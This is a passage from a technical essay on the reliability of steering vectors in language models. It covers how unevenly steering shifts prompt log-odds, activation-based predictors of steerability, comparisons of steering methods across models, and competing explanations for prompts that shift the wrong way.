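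In every dataset, the slopes varied widely and some were negative, meaning that steering toward the trait made it less likely. In several datasets, almost half were negative. Datasets with a high median slope tended to have one cluster of slopes around that median, while those with a low median more often had two clusters, as did the questions about preferring small immediate rewards. Sometimes one of the two clusters lay below zero. Sampling noise can't explain the variation, because a model's logits for a given prompt involve no random draws.

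*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* tested Llama-2-7B-Chat on 36 such datasets with a simpler measure, the change in log-odds between no steering and steering with a coefficient of 1. About a third of all prompts moved the wrong way, and the share ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets. Braun's thesis, which extends that paper, reports average shifts of 2.1 to 3.2 nats for the six most steerable datasets, where 9.5% to 22.5% of prompts still moved the wrong way.

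If the shifts were normally distributed with a third of them below zero, their standard deviation would be 2.3 times their mean. That is far too much variation for every prompt to be shifted by about the same amount.

### Averages that fit no prompt

Suppose every prompt starts at 50%, and each unit of the coefficient adds 3 nats on half of the prompts and subtracts 1 nat on the other half. The average is +1 nat, which describes neither half:

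| Coefficient | Prompts that gain 3 nats | Prompts that lose 1 nat | Average log-odds, as a probability | Average probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.2% | 88.1% | 11.9% | 44.2% |
| −1 | 4.7% | 73.1% | 26.9% | 38.9% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 95.3% | 26.9% | 73.1% | 61.1% |
| 2 | 99.8% | 11.9% | 88.1% | 55.8% |

The fourth column exactly matches the S-curve that the evidence account predicts for a vector that adds 1 nat to every prompt. In this example, averaging the probabilities instead would reveal the mixture, because that average rises to about 61% and then falls back toward 50%.

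Average probabilities can also follow an S-curve that no individual prompt follows. Suppose each prompt jumps from almost 0% to almost 100% at its own threshold coefficient. The average probability at any coefficient is then the share of thresholds below it. If the thresholds have a logistic distribution, which is bell-shaped, the average matches the curve that a constant shift would produce. The nats per unit of coefficient estimated from that curve then depend only on how widely the thresholds are spread. The belief dynamics equation fits averages closely, but that fit doesn't rule out prompts that behave this way.

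### Predicting reliability from activations

The activations used to build a vector partly indicate how reliable it will be. In these datasets, each training pair is one question shown twice, once with each of its two answers. One measure is the average cosine between the vector and the difference in activations within each pair. Another, d′, is the gap between the two classes' averages along the vector, divided by their typical standard deviation. Across the 36 datasets, higher values of both measures correlated with larger average shifts and fewer prompts that moved the wrong way.

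In Braun's thesis, the individual differences between pairs also had similar lengths across datasets, but many pointed in different directions and partly canceled when averaged, which shortened the vector. A typical difference was about twice as long as the vector in the most steerable datasets and more than four times as long in the least steerable ones. If all the differences in a dataset had the same length, their average cosine with the vector would be about 0.5 in the most steerable datasets and less than 0.25 in the least steerable ones.

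Part of the correlation between agreement and steerability is therefore automatic. A shorter vector moves the activations less at the same coefficient, so it would add fewer nats even if it pointed in exactly the right direction. But length doesn't explain why some prompts moved the wrong way, because shortening a vector weakens its effect without reversing it.

*Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (Bhattarai and Alhanai, 2026) measured how strongly such predictors correlate with steerability in six newer models on 38 datasets. The paper's signal-to-noise ratio is the squared distance between the two classes' averages divided by the total variance within the classes. Its correlation with steerability ranged from 0.69 to 0.82 across the models and was 0.76 overall, which corresponds to 58% of the variance in steerability. The correlation for pair agreement ranged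 from 0.63 to 0.82.

These figures concern the slope of each dataset's average log-odds, so they predict which concepts steer well on average, not how much prompts differ. The evidence account can explain why concepts with better-separated classes would steer better. In its Gaussian version, a coefficient of 1 adds D² nats to the log-odds, so the shift should be larger when the classes are better separated, but the same for every prompt.

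Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, used a predictor of steering success that doesn't depend on training pairs. Billa applied the model's output layer directly to hidden activations and counted how often the top token was the right answer. Across 24 two-way concepts, this accuracy at the best layer had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91, depending on the model, with the largest change in probability from steering. Steering worked well for continents, for example, but had almost no effect for odd and even numbers. The correlation was only 0.18 across concepts whose prompts and answers differed more in format, so the predictor may work only in controlled comparisons.

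### Other models and methods

A dataset that steers well in one model usually steers well in others. Tan and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.77 between steerability in Llama and in Qwen, despite the models' different sizes and training. How well steering works can still vary a lot between models, especially with other steering methods.

Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, tested three methods on up to 36 models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. Two of the methods try to replace worked examples in the prompt, on tasks such as giving antonyms or translating words. A function vector adds the average output of selected attention heads to the activation, while a task vector replaces the activation entirely. The table shows how many combinations of model and task regained most of the accuracy that five examples would give:

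| Method | At least 50% of five-example accuracy | At least 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Function vector, original settings | 47% | 20% |
| Function vector, tuned settings | 76% | 52% |
| Task vector | 69% | 35% |

The third method, DoLa, favors tokens whose probability rises between an earlier layer and the last. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, it raised the original 7-billion-parameter Llama's accuracy from 26% to 32% but lowered Qwen 2 72B's from 44% to 39%. Da Silva and colleagues looked for causes in the models' training and architecture but couldn't confirm any.

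Of the three, only function vectors add a vector, so only they bear directly on the evidence account. Low accuracy doesn't rule out a constant shift, because a vector that adds 3 nats to the right answer on every prompt will succeed where that answer trails by 2 nats and fail where it trails by 4. Some vectors were probably too weak at first, since tuning the coefficient and the number of attention heads helped considerably. But Da Silva and colleagues tried coefficients up to 64, and nearly half of the combinations still fell short of 90%. If larger coefficients had kept raising the right answer relative to the wrong ones, it should eventually have overtaken them.

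### Why prompts respond differently

Four explanations for the uneven shifts make different predictions:

| Explanation | Prompts that should shift less or the wrong way | What should make the shifts more even |
|---|---|---|
| The vector only partly matches the concept | Those where its other content favors the wrong answer | A cleaner vector |
| The concept isn't one direction | Those that express it in a way the average vector misses | A separate vector for each form of the concept |
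| Later layers respond differently by context | Those where these layers turn the vector into the wrong answer | A layer chosen for each prompt |
| The prompt already contains the vector's evidence | Those that already favor the concept | A vector built from independent evidence |

A vector that adds 1 nat toward a trait and 2 nats toward the letter A could produce the split between +3 and −1 nats. The shift toward the trait would be +3 nats where A expresses the trait and −1 where B does. Steering would still add fixed evidence, since both components are constant, but some of that evidence would favor the letter A rather than the trait.

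Tan and colleagues found biases like this. Steering often worked better when the answer showing the trait was a particular letter, or "Yes" instead of "No", even though they had balanced the letters and words when building the vectors. The favored letter varied between datasets. In some datasets these biases explained much of the variance in slopes, but in others they left most of it unexplained.

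Braun's comparison of seven kinds of training prompt also suggests that the uneven shifts come from the vectors. For the same trait, vectors from different kinds of prompt had cosine similarities as low as 0.07, yet they tended to succeed on the same datasets. Their effects on individual questions agreed much less and were sometimes negatively correlated. If certain questions were hard to steer in themselves, every vector should have failed on them.

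More training pairs probably wouldn't help. In most datasets, a vector from 100 pairs already had a cosine similarity above 0.9 with one from 500. Braun found directions that completely separated the two classes even in a less steerable dataset, but this is little evidence that a better vector exists, because in a space of 4,096 dimensions some direction will almost always separate 1,000 activations, whatever their labels.

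Bhattarai and Alhanai tested the explanation on artificial activations, for which they knew the concept's true direction. The signal-to-noise ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with how closely the vector matched that direction, and only −0.33 with the number of other active features. This supports the explanation that some concepts steer badly because the vector matches their direction poorly. However, the simulation assumed that the concept had a single direction, so its results couldn't have supported the alternative.

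If a trait were really several behaviors, we would expect low agreement between its training pairs. Braun favors this kind of explanation and argues that a single added vector is too simple for many traits. But in the same thesis, adding instructions to the training prompts made the pairs agree much more closely without making the resulting vectors more reliable. The pairs may have agreed because they shared the instructions' wording, in which case agreement isn't enough to show that a vector has captured the trait.

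*IDEEA* (2026) drops the assumption that a concept has a single direction. It clusters activations, builds several directions for the same concept and selects one based on the current activation. If one direction were enough to represent the concept, selecting among several should give no advantage over one well-estimated vector of the same length.

In a test where A expresses the trait on half of the questions and B on the other half, steering toward the trait requires later layers to respond to context. A vector added at the last layer changes the log-odds of A against B by the same amount on every question, so it favors the trait on half of them and disfavors it equally on the rest. A vector added earlier can favor the trait on every question only if later layers convert it into the right letter each time. Where they don't, the shift toward the trait may be small or negative.

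In *Where to Steer*, Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026) found that the best layer to steer varies between prompts. On 13 of the datasets from Tan and colleagues, a prompt's best layer was on average 3.8 layers from the best fixed layer in Llama-2-7B-Chat and 6.5 in Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat. Using each prompt's best layer raised steerability by 55% in Llama and 86% in Qwen. Those gains are upper limits, because choosing the best of 32 or 40 layers after seeing the results can never do worse than a fixed layer. But a small network that predicted the layer from the prompt also outperformed fixed layers on new questions, so at least some of the variation is systematic.

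Another possible explanation is that the prompt already contains some of the evidence the vector adds. Of the four explanations, only this one makes unequal shifts a correct response to evidence, because a model that reasoned well would discount whatever the vector repeats from the prompt. On a prompt that favors the concept, a negative coefficient should also have a larger effect than a positive one of the same size, because the positive one repeats known evidence while the negative one contradicts it.

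Overlap can't explain most shifts in the wrong direction. When evidence partly overlaps, Bayes' rule can lower a probability that was already very high. In the earlier example of two measurements whose errors had a correlation of 0.5, a vector that would give a probability of 80% on its own would lower a context's probability of 99% to about 98%. But it would raise any probability below 94%, including for every prompt that started around 50% or lower. Overlap also doesn't explain why the shift would depend on whether the answer is A or B.

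Tan and colleagues also tested the same vectors after adding instructions to adopt or reject a trait. Steering usually still worked, though less well on average. If overlap were the cause, a vector should weaken mainly after instructions to adopt the trait. Vectors showed a weak tendency to transfer worse when the instructions changed the model's unsteered behavior more, but that comparison doesn't separate instructions to adopt a trait from instructions to reject it.
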